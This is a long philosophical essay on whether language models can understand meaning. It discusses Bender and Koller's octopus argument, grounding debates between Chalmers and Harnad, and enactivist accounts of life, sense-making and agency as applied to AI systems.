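The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the problem to language models before chatbots were in wide use. They define meaning as a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$, a set of pairs that each match an expression $e$ with a communicative intent $i$ that a speaker could use it to convey. They define understanding as working out $i$ from $e$. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window that someone wants open. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on expressions is never given the intents and so can't learn the relation.

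"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) presents a thought experiment in which two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen life on land, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

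The octopus may pass as B in small talk, because its replies only have to be coherent. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one, and asks B for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what rope or coconuts are. It has noticed that these words turn up in similar places to "nails" and "mangos", and that B often answered messages about those with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may be satisfied, but Bender and Koller say that A supplied all of the reply's meaning. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. Here the octopus is supposed to fail, because the answer depends on what bears and sticks are like.

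Bender and Koller gave the bear prompt to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. One answer was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals" and got seven, six, ten and five, plus one reply with no number. They said that GPT-2 could not do the sum and, they would argue, neither could any other model trained only to predict text.

Bender and Koller were wrong about the arithmetic. GPT-3, which came out the same year and was also trained only to predict text, could reliably add two-digit numbers after seeing a few worked examples. Current chatbots also give sensible advice about bears, though this is a less direct test because their developers trained them further on people's ratings. Those ratings still gave the models no experience of bears. More generally, Bender and Koller expected a system trained only on form to fail a sufficiently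 sensitive test because it couldn't connect what it said to the world. Chalmers reports that the text-only version of GPT-4 did about as well on law school exams and similar tests as the version that also took in images.

A trained network can often handle a message that nobody has sent before. This weakens the argument that the octopus would fail because people keep saying new things, so that it would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. The octopus also has much less to learn from than a language model, because it hears only two people. A model's training text includes instructions for tying knots, accounts of ropes that snapped and arguments about which rope to buy. Bender and Koller say that the amount of text makes no difference, but it has made a great deal of difference to the advice that A can get.

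Other predictions still stand. Bender and Koller imagine a system trained on text and photographs, with nothing connecting the two, and ask it how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Today's systems can answer such questions, but their developers trained them on images together with text, which the thought experiment rules out. If someone laid a rope and a coconut in front of the octopus, it would have no obvious way to tell which was which.

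The conceptual part of the argument doesn't depend on how well a model performs. By Bender and Koller's definition, predicting expressions is different from recovering intents, however good the predictions are. They apply this consistently, saying that if a system trained only on separate texts in two languages learned to translate perfectly between them, accurate translation might turn out not to require understanding. But if any success can be reclassified as not requiring understanding, then neither successes nor failures are evidence about understanding, and the bear example can't test for it.

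The definition also doesn't rule out learning intents from text. A geologist can learn about an earthquake from a seismograph trace without having felt it. Bender and Koller accept that what the octopus learned reflects what A and B meant. They could reply that the geologist already knows what earthquakes and seismographs are, whereas the octopus has nothing to interpret the trace with. This argument is better than the one about the bear because it leaves open how much a system might learn and concerns what could determine the interpretation.

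*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that critics often treat several different objections as one. A model might lack any connection to the things its words stand for, or it might have no communicative intentions of its own. The octopus is lonely and wants to keep A talking, so it has intentions, but it doesn't know what a coconut is. A language model could in principle have the opposite problem, using words that are connected to coconuts without trying to say anything about them.

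Bender and Koller also appeal to how children learn. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't pick up German from it, and toddlers learned a new word from someone attending to the same object, but not from a voice behind a screen. These findings are poor evidence that words need perception, though they are good evidence that children need other people. The Dutch children could see and hear everything on the television, so a lack of sensory input can't explain why they learned no German.

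### What a learner could get from assertions

Some critics thought that text contains more than form. For example, programmers test their code by writing assertions into it, such as a line asserting that x equals 3 after a line that sets x to 3. Most of these assertions are true, so a learner who saw enough of them might work out what the code does. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues asked how much a learner could work out this way if it could ask about any assertion and always got a correct answer.

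In their model, each expression $e$ has a value in a context $\kappa$, written $[\![e \mid \kappa]\!]$, where the context is the text around it. The learner may ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, but nobody ever tells it what the value is. It has to give each expression a representation $\mu(e)$, after a finite number of questions, so that a fixed procedure $\delta$ can tell from the representations alone which expressions agree:

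$$[\![e \mid \kappa]\!] = [\![e' \mid \kappa]\!] \iff \delta(\mu(e), \mu(e') \mid \kappa) = 1$$

Merrill and colleagues call this emulation. They show that it is always possible if every expression has the same value wherever it can occur, a property they call strong transparency. The learner puts all possible expressions in a fixed order and labels each one with the position of the first expression that matches it. Take a language with just six expressions, in the arbitrary order 3, 1, 2, 1+1, 1+2, 2+1:

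| Expression | First match in the list | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1+1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1+2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2+1 | 3 | 1 |

The learner can now tell that 1+2 and 2+1 refer to the same thing and that 1+1 refers to something else, but not that any of them refer to numbers. If the six expressions stood for colours, and the same ones matched, it would get the same answers and assign the same labels. So perfect emulation wouldn't by itself determine what the expressions refer to, and Merrill and colleagues accept that a system without grounding can't understand meaning in that sense.

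Emulation can fail when an expression's value depends on its context, as with a variable in a program or the word "it" in English. Merrill and colleagues consider programs that check whether a visible number $n$ is less than a hidden number $M$, which is the same in every program and may be infinite. The learner has to represent the expression that makes this check, "leq()", and the expression "True". Suppose it tests whether the two agree when $n$ is 10, 500 and 1,000,000, and they do each time. Then $M$ could be infinite, so that they always agree, or it could be 1,000,001, so that they stop agreeing when $n$ reaches 1,000,001. The learner can try bigger numbers, but it has to stop eventually, and some finite $M$ will always fit the results so far. It will give the expressions the same representations whether $M$ is infinite or has that finite value, so it will be wrong in one of the two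 cases.

This limit holds only if the learner must be right in infinitely many contexts. If $n$ could never exceed a million, the learner could learn all it needed about $M$ in about 20 questions, by halving the range each time. Giving the learner eyes would not remove the limit if it could only watch the programs run, because a finite number of runs would reveal no more than the answers do. The theorem therefore gives little support to the idea that perception is what the learner lacks.

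The model also leaves out much of ordinary language. It makes a word's value depend only on the surrounding text, but what "that dog" refers to may depend on which dog is in the room. It allows no mistakes, though people who understand English make many. It also leaves out conversation and any clues that text might contain besides assertions. Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect these to be harder to learn than code.

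### Thought without senses

The psychologists Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy argued in 2023 that word meaning in both people and AI systems must be grounded in perception and action. Chalmers states one version of the case against language models as two premises, that they have no senses and that genuine thought requires senses. He mainly disputes the second. He asks us to imagine a "pure thinker", which has never had senses and has no mental images, judging that one plus one is two and going on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. This seems coherent, and he holds that what we can coherently conceive is possible unless something shows otherwise.

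Thinking might require senses if it turned out to have a hidden nature that involved them. Chalmers considers several theories that could imply this and finds that the plausible version of each covers only some thoughts. For example, seeing red may be part of having the concept of red, but it is much less plausible that any sensation is part of having the concept of two. Even the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, who thinks that all human concepts have a sensory basis, allows that an AI system might have concepts without one. Aristotle and Aquinas thought that angels could think without ever having had senses, though people couldn't.

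Chalmers accepts that a pure thinker couldn't fully grasp "red", "painful" or "loud", or perhaps "walking". It probably couldn't think about Barack Obama or water either, since those concepts seem to require a causal connection to the things themselves. But he thinks that a being that could also read and write might get that connection from language. If it read enough about Obama, it could think about him, much as most people do after only reading about him in the news. It would still understand "red" only as a colour-blind person might. Chalmers claims only that a lack of senses doesn't prevent language models from thinking, not that they do think.

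Harnad's position on mathematics implies an answer. He says "2 + 2 = 4" has meaning in the heads of the people who use it, and a machine manipulating the same symbols has only rules about their shapes. On this view, Chalmers has assumed what he needed to explain. His pure thinker already judges that one plus one is two, but the grounding problem is to explain how its symbol for two came to be about two. Chalmers says he isn't offering a theory of what gives thoughts their content, so imagining a pure thinker doesn't solve Harnad's problem.

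But arithmetic is awkward for Harnad as well. He thinks that words such as "if" don't need grounding, because they have no referents and a learner can pick up the rules for using them from text. "Plus" also seems to be a matter of following rules, and nobody can perceive infinitely many primes. Harnad needs to explain why rules would be enough for "if" but not for "plus".

The two disagree less about words like "rope". Both think that a mind sealed off from the world couldn't have the concept, but they differ over whether text can provide the connection. Chalmers thinks it can, because people wrote "rope" partly as a result of dealing with ropes. Harnad replies that a dictionary has the same connection and understands nothing. The words in a dictionary still refer, so his reply counts at most against the claim that a model understands its words, not against the claim that they refer. The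 comparison is also weaker for understanding, because a model, unlike a dictionary, can advise someone on how to get down a cliff with a rope that is too short.

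## The enactive view of how living things come to have meaning

Harnad asked how a symbol comes to be about a horse, whereas enactivists start with creatures that have no symbols and ask how anything comes to matter to them. The term "enaction" comes from *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by the biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism*, they defined cognition as the "bringing forth" of domains of significance through an organism's activity, which is shaped by its past interactions with its environment. Later enactivists usually illustrate this with a bacterium swimming towards sugar.

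*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, tumbles briefly, and sets off again in a more or less random direction. As Thompson (2011) notes, bacteria register how fast the concentration of a chemical is changing as they swim. If the concentration of sugar is rising, the bacterium swims for longer before its next tumble. It therefore spends more time swimming towards the sugar than away from it, and gradually moves to where there is more.

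A chemist could describe all of this without mentioning food. Enactivists think the description would leave out something true, which is that the sugar is good for the bacterium. They try to explain what makes this true without appealing to an observer.

### A cell that makes itself

In Santiago, Chile, in the early 1970s, Varela and the biologist Humberto Maturana tried to say what makes a cell alive. Their answer was autopoiesis, or self-production. *Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela, 2002) defines an autopoietic system as a network of processes that make and break down components, which in turn continuously regenerate the network and make the system a distinguishable unit in the domain where it exists.

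The bacterium meets both conditions. Sugar enters through its membrane, and enzymes break it down. The cell uses the energy and the fragments to build more enzymes and more membrane. The membrane holds the enzymes close enough together for the reactions to continue. A car factory, by contrast, makes cars and relies on people to build and repair it.

Thompson and Stapleton (2008), in *Making Sense of Sense-Making*, call this arrangement operational closure, because every process in the network depends on some other process in it. Matter and energy still have to flow through an operationally closed cell. Thompson and Stapleton use "autonomy" for the general case, a network whose processes sustain one another and so mark the system off from its surroundings. A nervous system, an immune system or an insect colony might be autonomous in this sense, although none of them produces a boundary around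 itself as a cell does. Di Paolo and Thompson (2014), in *The Enactive Approach*, therefore warn that the common name "autopoietic enactivism" can mislead, because the theory has moved some way from Maturana and Varela's original account.

### Precariousness and the standard it sets

Enactivists call living cells precarious. In the definition that Thompson and Stapleton take from Ezequiel Di Paolo, a system is precarious if its component processes "would tend to run down or extinguish" without the organisation of the whole, even if the physical conditions were otherwise the same. If someone burst a bacterium and left the pieces in the same warm broth, the enzymes would work for a while, but they would break down and nothing would replace them. A thermostat isn't precarious in this sense, because its parts would last just as well if someone took it apart and left them in a drawer.

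The philosopher Hans Jonas had reached a similar idea by thinking about metabolism. A stone persists by keeping its matter, while a bacterium persists by replacing its matter and is dead if the replacement stops for good. Jonas concluded that an organism's existence is its own achievement, because it exists only as long as it keeps doing something. He described life as saying "Yes!" to itself, and suggested that mortality brought value into an otherwise indifferent universe.

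Weber and Varela combine Jonas's idea with autopoiesis. Because the bacterium has to act to keep existing, things around it can help or hinder it. They quote Varela's earlier remark that sucrose is significant as food only when a bacterium swims towards it and uses it to keep itself going. They distinguish an organism's environment, which is the physical influences that reach it, from its world, which is how those influences affect its survival. Radio waves are part of the bacterium's environment but not its world, because they make no difference to its survival.

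Immanuel Kant argued that people cannot make sense of even a blade of grass without thinking of it as having purposes. On Weber and Varela's reading, he never settled whether the purposes belonged to the grass or only to the human way of understanding it. They think the purposes are real, partly because a self-producing system is already directed at maintaining itself. They also draw on Jonas's claim that "life can only be known by life". We know from our own case what it is to want to go on existing, so we can recognise the same thing in a bacterium that swims away from a harmful chemical.

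The fact that we see purposes in bacteria is weak evidence that they have them. People who watch a film of triangles moving around a screen also see the triangles chase and hide from one another. If bacteria have purposes and triangles don't, the difference must lie in how bacteria work, so the enactive view depends mainly on the argument from self-production.

### Adaptivity and sense-making

Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, added adaptivity to the account because autopoiesis, or self-production, cannot by itself make one situation better than another for a bacterium that would survive both. A system either produces itself or it doesn't, so autopoiesis sets only an all-or-nothing standard.

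Suppose that a bacterium dies if its energy store falls below 20 units. Two bacteria each have 60 units, but one is losing five a minute and the other is gaining five. Both are producing themselves, so by the standard of self-production alone they are doing equally well. Now suppose that the first bacterium can detect that its supply is falling and changes direction in response. It is then treating losing energy as worse than gaining it, well before it is in danger of dying.

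Di Paolo called this capacity adaptivity. An adaptive system regulates its states and its interactions with its surroundings in relation to the limits within which it can survive. Adaptivity accounts for conditions such as stress, fatigue and illness, which are bad for an organism without being fatal. Thompson (2011) also describes simple systems that produce and repair their own boundary but have no metabolism inside. These systems cannot adjust their relations with their surroundings as a bacterium does.

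Barandiaran and Moreno argue that adaptivity requires a regulatory subsystem that is partly decoupled from the rest of the organism. In *E. coli*, one set of proteins carries signals from the receptors to the swimming motors, and another digests the sugar. This separation lets the bacterium respond quickly, but it also means that the chemicals that attract it can differ from the ones that feed it. In the 1960s the biologist Julius Adler found that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can hardly use as food and isn't attracted to some that it can use.

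An enactivist can call the first case a mistake because the bacterium spends energy on something that doesn't help keep it alive. But the bacterium swims in direct response to what is at its receptors. If swimming this way usually leads to food, that is largely because natural selection favoured bacteria with useful receptors. This seems to bring in evolutionary history, which teleosemantics relies on and enactivists hoped to do without. They can reply that history explains why the receptors work, while the bacterium's present needs explain why reaching sugar is a success. That seems right for an organism whose needs are as clear as a bacterium's.

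Autopoiesis and adaptivity are together enough for what enactivists call sense-making, which Thompson developed at length in *Mind in Life* (2007). An organism makes sense of its surroundings by regulating how it interacts with them according to what is good or bad for its survival. The value of sugar to a bacterium depends on the relation between the two, not on the molecule alone, much as chocolate is poisonous to a dog but harmless to a human.

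Sense-making bears most directly on one of the three questions about the walker's glass of water, whether anything matters to the system. It leaves open whether the bacterium feels anything. Weber and Varela say that even the simplest organism has a subjective perspective. *Could All Life Be Sentient* (Thompson, 2022) distinguishes the ability to respond to a stimulus from the ability to feel, unless the organism is responding to something's being pleasant or unpleasant. Someone could therefore accept that sugar matters to the bacterium and still doubt that the bacterium enjoys it.

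### Other kinds of enactivism

Some self-described enactivists don't give life this role. *Living systems* separates the views of Varela, Thompson and Di Paolo from others that are called enactivist only because they emphasise the interaction between organism and environment. Two of these other views have quite different requirements for a body.

The psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë proposed a sensorimotor theory of perception in 2001. On their view, seeing is a skill, a practical grasp of how movement changes what the senses take in. Someone who sees a plate as round is ready for its outline to narrow as they step to one side. Perception therefore requires a body that can move, sense and use the connection between the two. The theory does not require that the body be at risk of dying, so a robot with no needs could in principle meet the requirement. The bacterium has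 the beginnings of such a skill, since the sugar concentration it registers changes as it swims.

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) that basic minds lack content, by which they mean a way of representing the world that could be true or false. The rings in a tree trunk correspond to the tree's age, but they can't be true or false. Hutto and Myin think the same holds for the internal states of simple creatures. Natural selection has made some bacteria respond to sugar, and in that sense their activity is directed at sugar, but nothing in them represents that sugar is nearby. On Hutto and Myin's account, content appears only when creatures master public practices that have standards for getting things right, above all language.

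The complaint that a language model has no body could therefore mean that it can't explore the world by moving, or that it doesn't keep itself in existence. Giving it a camera on wheels might address the first problem but not the second. On Hutto and Myin's account, the body is less decisive for content, though they think language grew out of the activities of creatures with bodies.

### From swimming to conversation

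A bacterium's sense-making is much simpler than a conversation. Barandiaran and Moreno describe some of the early steps between the two, in which self-moving organisms develop more complex behaviour and eventually need a nervous system to coordinate it. *Large Models of What* (Birhane and McGann, 2024) sets out a broader scheme that Thompson and Varela proposed in 2001. It has an organic domain of living bodies, a sensorimotor domain of skilful activity and an intersubjective domain of people dealing with one another, and each affects the others. For example, people get hungry because of their biology, but their society's mealtimes and cuisine affect when they get hungry and what for.

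Habits belong mainly to the sensorimotor domain. Someone who smokes after every coffee strengthens the craving that leads to the next cigarette. If they stop, the craving eventually fades. Like the bacterium, the habit depends on conditions that its own activity helps to maintain. It also brings a standard unrelated to survival, since missing a cigarette disrupts the habit even though it is better for the smoker's lungs. In a passage that Thompson and Stapleton quote, Di Paolo includes "organized bundles of habits" and the living organism among the self-sustaining identities that can set norms for cognition.

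This move matters because most of what people think about has little to do with staying alive. But it is less clear that anything goes badly when a habit ends. A former smoker isn't worse off for having quit, and a habit has no interests of its own. Enactivists would do better to say that habits create standards for the person who has them. A guitarist who has practised a chord for years can feel that a finger is in the wrong place, even though the wrong note does her body no harm.

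People also make sense of things through interacting with each other, which Hanne De Jaegher and Di Paolo named participatory sense-making in 2007. These interactions can develop in ways that nobody involved intends. For example, two people who meet in a narrow corridor may both step the same way to let the other pass, then both correct themselves and end up face to face again because of how their movements combine. Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026) stress in *Incorporating Machine-Others* that participatory sense-making takes at least two autonomous agents who remain autonomous throughout. If one person in the corridor picked up the other and moved them, they would get past each other without having solved the problem together.

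In *Linguistic Bodies* (2018), Di Paolo, Elena Cuffari and De Jaegher extended this account to language. As Birhane and McGann summarise their view, a linguistic act manages a tension in a shared activity. Suppose a candidate makes a joke at a job interview because everyone is nervous. The joke eases the tension, but the interviewers may now wonder whether she is serious about the job, and her next answer has to deal with that. An utterance is incomplete because it responds to someone else or anticipates their response, and because it tends to create new problems as it solves old ones. According to Birhane and McGann, these unresolved tensions keep a conversation moving.

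An infant can take part in linguistic exchanges before it has any words. If its father treats "ba" as a request for the ball and rolls it over, the infant can learn to use the sound that way, even if it didn't mean anything so definite at first. Cuffari and colleagues call this projection and regard it as a normal part of learning to speak. Over time, children adopt other people's words and ways of speaking, and can then argue with someone who isn't there or write to a reader they will never meet. Enactivists therefore think solitary thought and writing develop out of interaction between people. Birhane and McGann say that the most basic linguistic exchange looks more like playing with a pre-verbal infant, or perhaps a pet, than like producing grammatical sentences.

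This is a plausible account of how children learn to talk, and it fits the finding that toddlers learn words better from someone who is attending to the same object as they are. But by itself it doesn't show that language can't be learned another way.

### Searle's brain and the enactive body

Searle and the enactivists both look to biology for what a program lacks, but Searle looks only to the brain, whose causal powers he thinks suffice for intentionality. In a 1983 book, he wrote that each of us is already a brain in a vat, the vat being the skull. On this view, the body and the world supply the brain with signals, but in principle the same signals could come from elsewhere without changing what the person thinks.

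Thompson and Stapleton hold that events inside the head are never cognition on their own, but only part of a process between an organism and its surroundings. They consider it a category mistake to say that neurons think, because thinking is something people and animals do. They quote Di Paolo's comparison with a baby, whom you couldn't identify as a twin by inspecting her alone, however closely you looked.

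Being a twin is a relation, but the dispute is over whether thinking is one too. Searle can also agree that people think and neurons don't, because he holds that understanding is a feature of the brain as a whole, just as liquidity is a feature of water though no single molecule is liquid.

Enactivists can point out that when someone lies still in the dark working out 17 times 6, her brain is still regulating her breathing and heartbeat, and that she learned arithmetic from people and with the help of objects. Searle can accept all this and say that these things cause or support her thinking without being part of it. Thompson and the neuroscientist Diego Cosmelli argue that to keep a brain working normally, a vat would have to supply blood, control its chemistry and respond to the brain's signals much as a body does, so it would amount to a substitute body. This makes the brain in a vat a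 much worse example of a mind without a body, but it leaves open whether the brain thinks with the body's help or the whole system does the thinking.

Like Searle, enactivists don't have to limit minds to the materials of life on Earth. Thompson and Stapleton say nothing in principle rules out autonomy without autopoiesis. Enactivists have the advantage of specifying what to look for, whereas Searle never identifies the causal powers that matter. An engineer could at least begin to check whether a machine's processes sustain one another and whether they would run down in isolation.

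### Whether staying alive is good for a bacterium

A candle flame melts the wax that feeds it, and if the burning stops, the heat that sustained it soon disappears. The flame is precarious and helps to keep itself going, but few people would say that oxygen is good for it. Enactivists can answer that a flame doesn't build its own boundary and can't do anything different when the wax runs low. The bacterium can change what it does when food runs low, and the theory includes this ability under the name "adaptivity".

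Someone could still accept every fact about how the bacterium regulates itself and deny that survival is good for it. Barrett finds the theory ambiguous on this point. The original version was proscriptive, meaning that it ruled certain things out. A bacterium with less than 20 units of energy will cease to exist, so it must avoid falling below that level to survive. Claiming that the bacterium is trying to survive, or that survival has value for it, goes further. Barrett argues that Weber and Varela leave unclear how far they go beyond the original claim, and that later work on adaptivity helps but doesn't remove the ambiguity.

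Biologists can hardly avoid using some standard for how well an organism is doing, since starvation and injury are ways of doing badly. This seems enough to justify saying that sugar is good for a bacterium, in the modest sense in which rain is good for grass. It doesn't show that the bacterium has a point of view from which the sugar is good. Enactivists need something closer to this stronger claim if they want to say that meaning begins with the cell.

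### The difference between being good for a creature and being represented by it

Chocolate is bad for dogs, but a dog that finds a bar will eat it with apparent pleasure. The chocolate doesn't mean "poison" to the dog. So a thing can be good or bad for a creature even if the creature doesn't represent it that way, or doesn't represent it at all.

The bacterium raises the same difficulty. When *E. coli* swims towards a chemical it can't use, we could say either that it wrongly represented the chemical as food or that it correctly detected a molecular shape that happens to be useless this time. Its needs explain why the swim wasted energy, but not which description is right. Word meanings require finer distinctions, since "renate" (having kidneys) and "cordate" (having a heart) differ in meaning even if they apply to all the same animals.

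Hutto and Myin would say there is no fact about which description is correct, because the bacterium has no content. Autopoietic enactivists don't need to disagree, since they mostly claim that sugar has significance for the bacterium. Thompson and Stapleton describe intentionality as a relation to something beyond the system's present state, not as a picture of it. On this reply, though, the example of the bacterium may show how things begin to matter, but not how a sentence about sugar can be true or false. The later steps have to explain that.

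### From metabolism to prime numbers

A student who says that 91 is prime is wrong, because 91 is 7 times 13. Her mistake doesn't damage her health, and she would still be wrong if everyone in the room agreed with her. It is hard to see how a standard that began with a cell's survival could explain why she is wrong.

Thompson states the enactive position as the thesis that life and mind are continuous. We need the same concepts to explain both, namely individuality, agency, sense-making and value. The student's mistake breaks the standards of counting and proof, and she can make it because she has joined a practice that has those standards. The thesis doesn't imply that her metabolism tests numbers for factors. Her body matters because it makes her someone who can take part in the practice, be corrected and care about the correction.

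Thompson and Stapleton argue that abstract problem-solving presupposes this broader, emotional kind of sense-making. They cite a 2008 review by the neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa, which found that brain regions once thought to deal with emotion also take part in cognition, and vice versa. The student's unease about 91 may well be part of what leads her to check it. But the review is about brains like hers, so although it gives good reason to think that human reasoning depends on emotion, it gives little reason to think that all reasoning must. Similarly, a study of birds could show that their flight depends on feathers without showing that nothing else could fly.

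Appealing to shared practice also raises a problem for enactivists. If the practice of arithmetic settles what counts as a mistake about 91, it seems to set the standard of correctness that enactivists wanted life to set, and we can ask why every participant has to be alive. An enactivist might answer that a practice needs people who have something at stake and so bother to correct one another. Without them, the use of the word "prime" might change, but no use would be an error. This is a strong reason to think that the practice as a whole depends on living participants, but a weaker reason to think that each participant must be alive, because a newcomer with nothing at stake might still follow rules that others maintain.

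### Organisms that depend on microbes

A cow can't digest the cellulose in grass with its own enzymes. Microbes in its stomach break it down, and the cow lives largely on what they release. Such cases make it harder to think of an organism as a self-producing individual. Reynolds and Baedke (2025), in *From Autopoiesis to Symbiotic Entanglement*, argue that research on metabolism and on microbes living in larger organisms challenges the ideas of self-production, autonomy and operational closure. They think it points instead to symbiosis and to heteronomy, in which outside influences help govern what an organism does. They also want enactivists to explain how their view of the whole organism fits with biology that studies organisms by taking them apart. They conclude that enactivists should moderate their commitment to autopoiesis, but don't suggest abandoning enactivism.

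Part of the answer is that an operationally closed system can still depend on its surroundings, as enactivists have always said. The bacterium needs sugar that it didn't make. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer also complain in *Laying down a forking path*, a paper about a different theory of living systems, that other writers tend to overlook the distinction between a system's structure and its organisation. The structure is its particular set of parts, and the organisation is the pattern of relations that makes it the kind of system it is. A cow can lose some microbes and gain others while keeping that pattern.

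The case is harder when the microbes help to produce the cow's body, because they then seem to be part of the self-producing network. Thompson and Stapleton allow that such a network can extend beyond an animal's skin, so the autonomous system might be the cow together with its microbes. *Entangled Agencies* (2026) recommends a pluralist approach that combines the enactive focus on individuals with the study of sympoiesis, or making together, in a host and its microbes.

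This saves the theory but makes its standard less definite. An antibiotic might cure the cow's infection and kill many of the microbes that digest its food. Whether that is good or bad depends on whether we mean for the cow, the microbes or the combination. The example of a single bacterium in a sugar gradient makes the enactive account look tidier than it is for most animals, though the cow still has something to lose. Because the cow depends on microbes, enactivists also cannot deny that a system is autonomous merely because it needs others to keep it going.

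## What enactivists conclude about language models

Decades before ChatGPT, the American philosophers John Haugeland and Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers would not understand language as long as nothing mattered to them. In *Understanding Natural Language* (1979), Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". Dreyfus argued for decades that a machine without a body and the concerns that come with it could not have common sense. Enactivists share much of this view, and the success of language models has forced them to decide how much of it to keep.

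### Knowing what is relevant

Marvin Minsky, who ran the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT, thought that a computer could acquire common sense if programmers gave it a few million facts about everyday objects. Dreyfus replied that the real problem was determining which of those facts were relevant in a given situation.

When a dinner guest spills red wine on a pale carpet, it matters that wine stains and that the guest is embarrassed, but not that wine bottles usually hold 750 millilitres. A programmer could add a rule to pick out the relevant facts, but then the program would need another rule for when to apply that one, and so on. Dreyfus thought that people avoid this regress because they don't start from a list of facts. The host has a body, a home and an upbringing, so she notices the stain and the guest's red face at once. Dreyfus concluded that a formal system, which has none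 of these, would lack common sense and fail at anything that required it.

Dreyfus was right that a few million facts would be too few. But Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, point out that GPT-3 often seems to know which facts are relevant, at least in a practical sense of "know". Researchers used to test for common sense with sentences like "The waiter took the soup back to the kitchen because it was cold", where a program had to work out whether the soup or the kitchen was cold. Barandiaran and Almendros report that the best-known test of this kind, the Winograd schema challenge, is now obsolete. Models have also passed harder tests designed to defeat them.

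Someone could defend Dreyfus by saying that users hide the failures when they ignore a silly suggestion and steer the chat back on course, but this gives no reason to think that the failures come from a lack of concern. Barandiaran and Almendros imagine an unsupervised system that is 98 per cent accurate and still ends up putting eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge instead of a cake in the oven. If each step independently had a 98 per cent chance of going right, a 50-step recipe would go entirely right only about 36 per cent of the time. Because this argument depends on error rates, it gets weaker whenever developers make a model more reliable.

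Haugeland's remark is harder to refute than Dreyfus's prediction. A chatbot can tell the host to blot the wine and reassure the guest without caring about the carpet or the guest. Language models have undermined the inference that a system that doesn't care can't be competent.

### Embodiment, participation and precariousness

Birhane and McGann argue that human language has three features that language models lack. It is embodied, since people speak with gestures, tone and timing as well as words. It is participatory, since speakers shape one another's utterances as they talk. And it is precarious, since speakers have something to lose if a conversation goes wrong. A job candidate who jokes with her interviewers risks losing the job, whereas a model that generates the same joke risks nothing. They conclude that language models in their present form can't be linguistic agents in the way people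 are.

They also think that enthusiasts assume, without grounds, that a language is a complete thing which a model could capture and that a large enough body of data could contain all of it. Downes, a writer on education and technology, objects that he doesn't know anyone who would claim either. Either way, enthusiasts don't need these assumptions to say that a model understands English. No English speaker knows all of English, and people understand a great deal after learning from a patchy sample.

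Birhane and McGann's main example is algospeak, the coded vocabulary that people use to get past automatic moderation on social media. Users who feared that a platform would suppress videos about suicide started to write "unalive" instead of "kill". If the platform starts to suppress that word too, they need a new one. They are dealing with the platform and with one another at the same time, and they could lose their audience or their account. Birhane and McGann argue that these people are using language to act under pressure, and that a body of text records only part of what they are doing.

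A model trained on enough of these posts can explain what "unalive" means and suggest a replacement if asked. But it has no videos to protect, so it has no reason of its own to look for one. The example is good evidence that language models have no stake in the pressures that make people change their language, but weaker evidence that they can't understand the changed language.

Birhane and McGann compare the developers of language models to aeronautical engineers, whose goals differ from those of zoologists who study animal flight. The comparison seems fair, but aeroplanes do fly, so it helps their case only if taking part in a language is more like being a bird than like flying.

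### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran and Almendros give a more precise test. They start with an idea shared by definitions of agency in fields such as robotics and philosophy, that an agent is a system that does something by itself according to some goals or norms. They then apply three conditions that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed in 2009.

The first requirement for agency is individuality, which means that an agent must produce or at least sustain itself, and so distinguish itself from its surroundings, as a bacterium does. Barandiaran and Almendros find it hard to say even what the system is in GPT's case. It might be the text being processed, the fixed series of operations that transforms the text, or the hardware, which stays the same whatever it calculates, and even if it calculates nothing. People have to maintain all three.

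A system can meet this condition while depending on others, as a cow depends on its microbes. But the cow's own activity helps keep it alive, whereas GPT-3's calculations do nothing to preserve its weights. A popular model does give its developer a reason to keep the servers running, but that isn't enough to meet the condition, since a popular song gives its publisher a similar reason to keep it in print.

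The second condition is normativity, which means that an agent's norms must come from its own need to keep itself going. A bacterium that swims the wrong way may starve, but a wrong answer does nothing to GPT-3. Wrong predictions did change its weights during training, but according to a formula its developers had chosen. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, agree that mainstream AI has largely neglected norms that belong to the system itself. In reinforcement learning, which Sutton helped found, a system acts, receives feedback and adjusts what it does. He and Rafiee think this comes closer to the enactive picture, although important parts are still missing or poorly developed.

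The third condition, interactional asymmetry, requires the agent to be the source of what it does. When a nurse washes and feeds a patient, the nurse is the source of those actions, even though they meet the patient's needs. Barandiaran and Almendros think that a language model mostly fails this condition too, because it does nothing until a prompt arrives. They grant that it partly meets the condition because its output feeds back into its input, so it can alter its own later calculations, especially when developers connect it to software that lets it act repeatedly.

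Language models fail the first two conditions because of how people build and run them, so even a model that never made a mistake would fail. This gives good reason to doubt that anything matters to a language model. But these are conditions for agency, and they don't settle whether a model's words refer or whether it understands them. To conclude that it understands nothing, one also has to assume that only agents understand. Enactivists assume something like this because they regard understanding as a form of sense-making. Someone who thinks that understanding consists of handling information in the right way can accept everything that Barandiaran and Almendros conclude about agency without concluding that models understand nothing.

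### Whether models notice their mistakes

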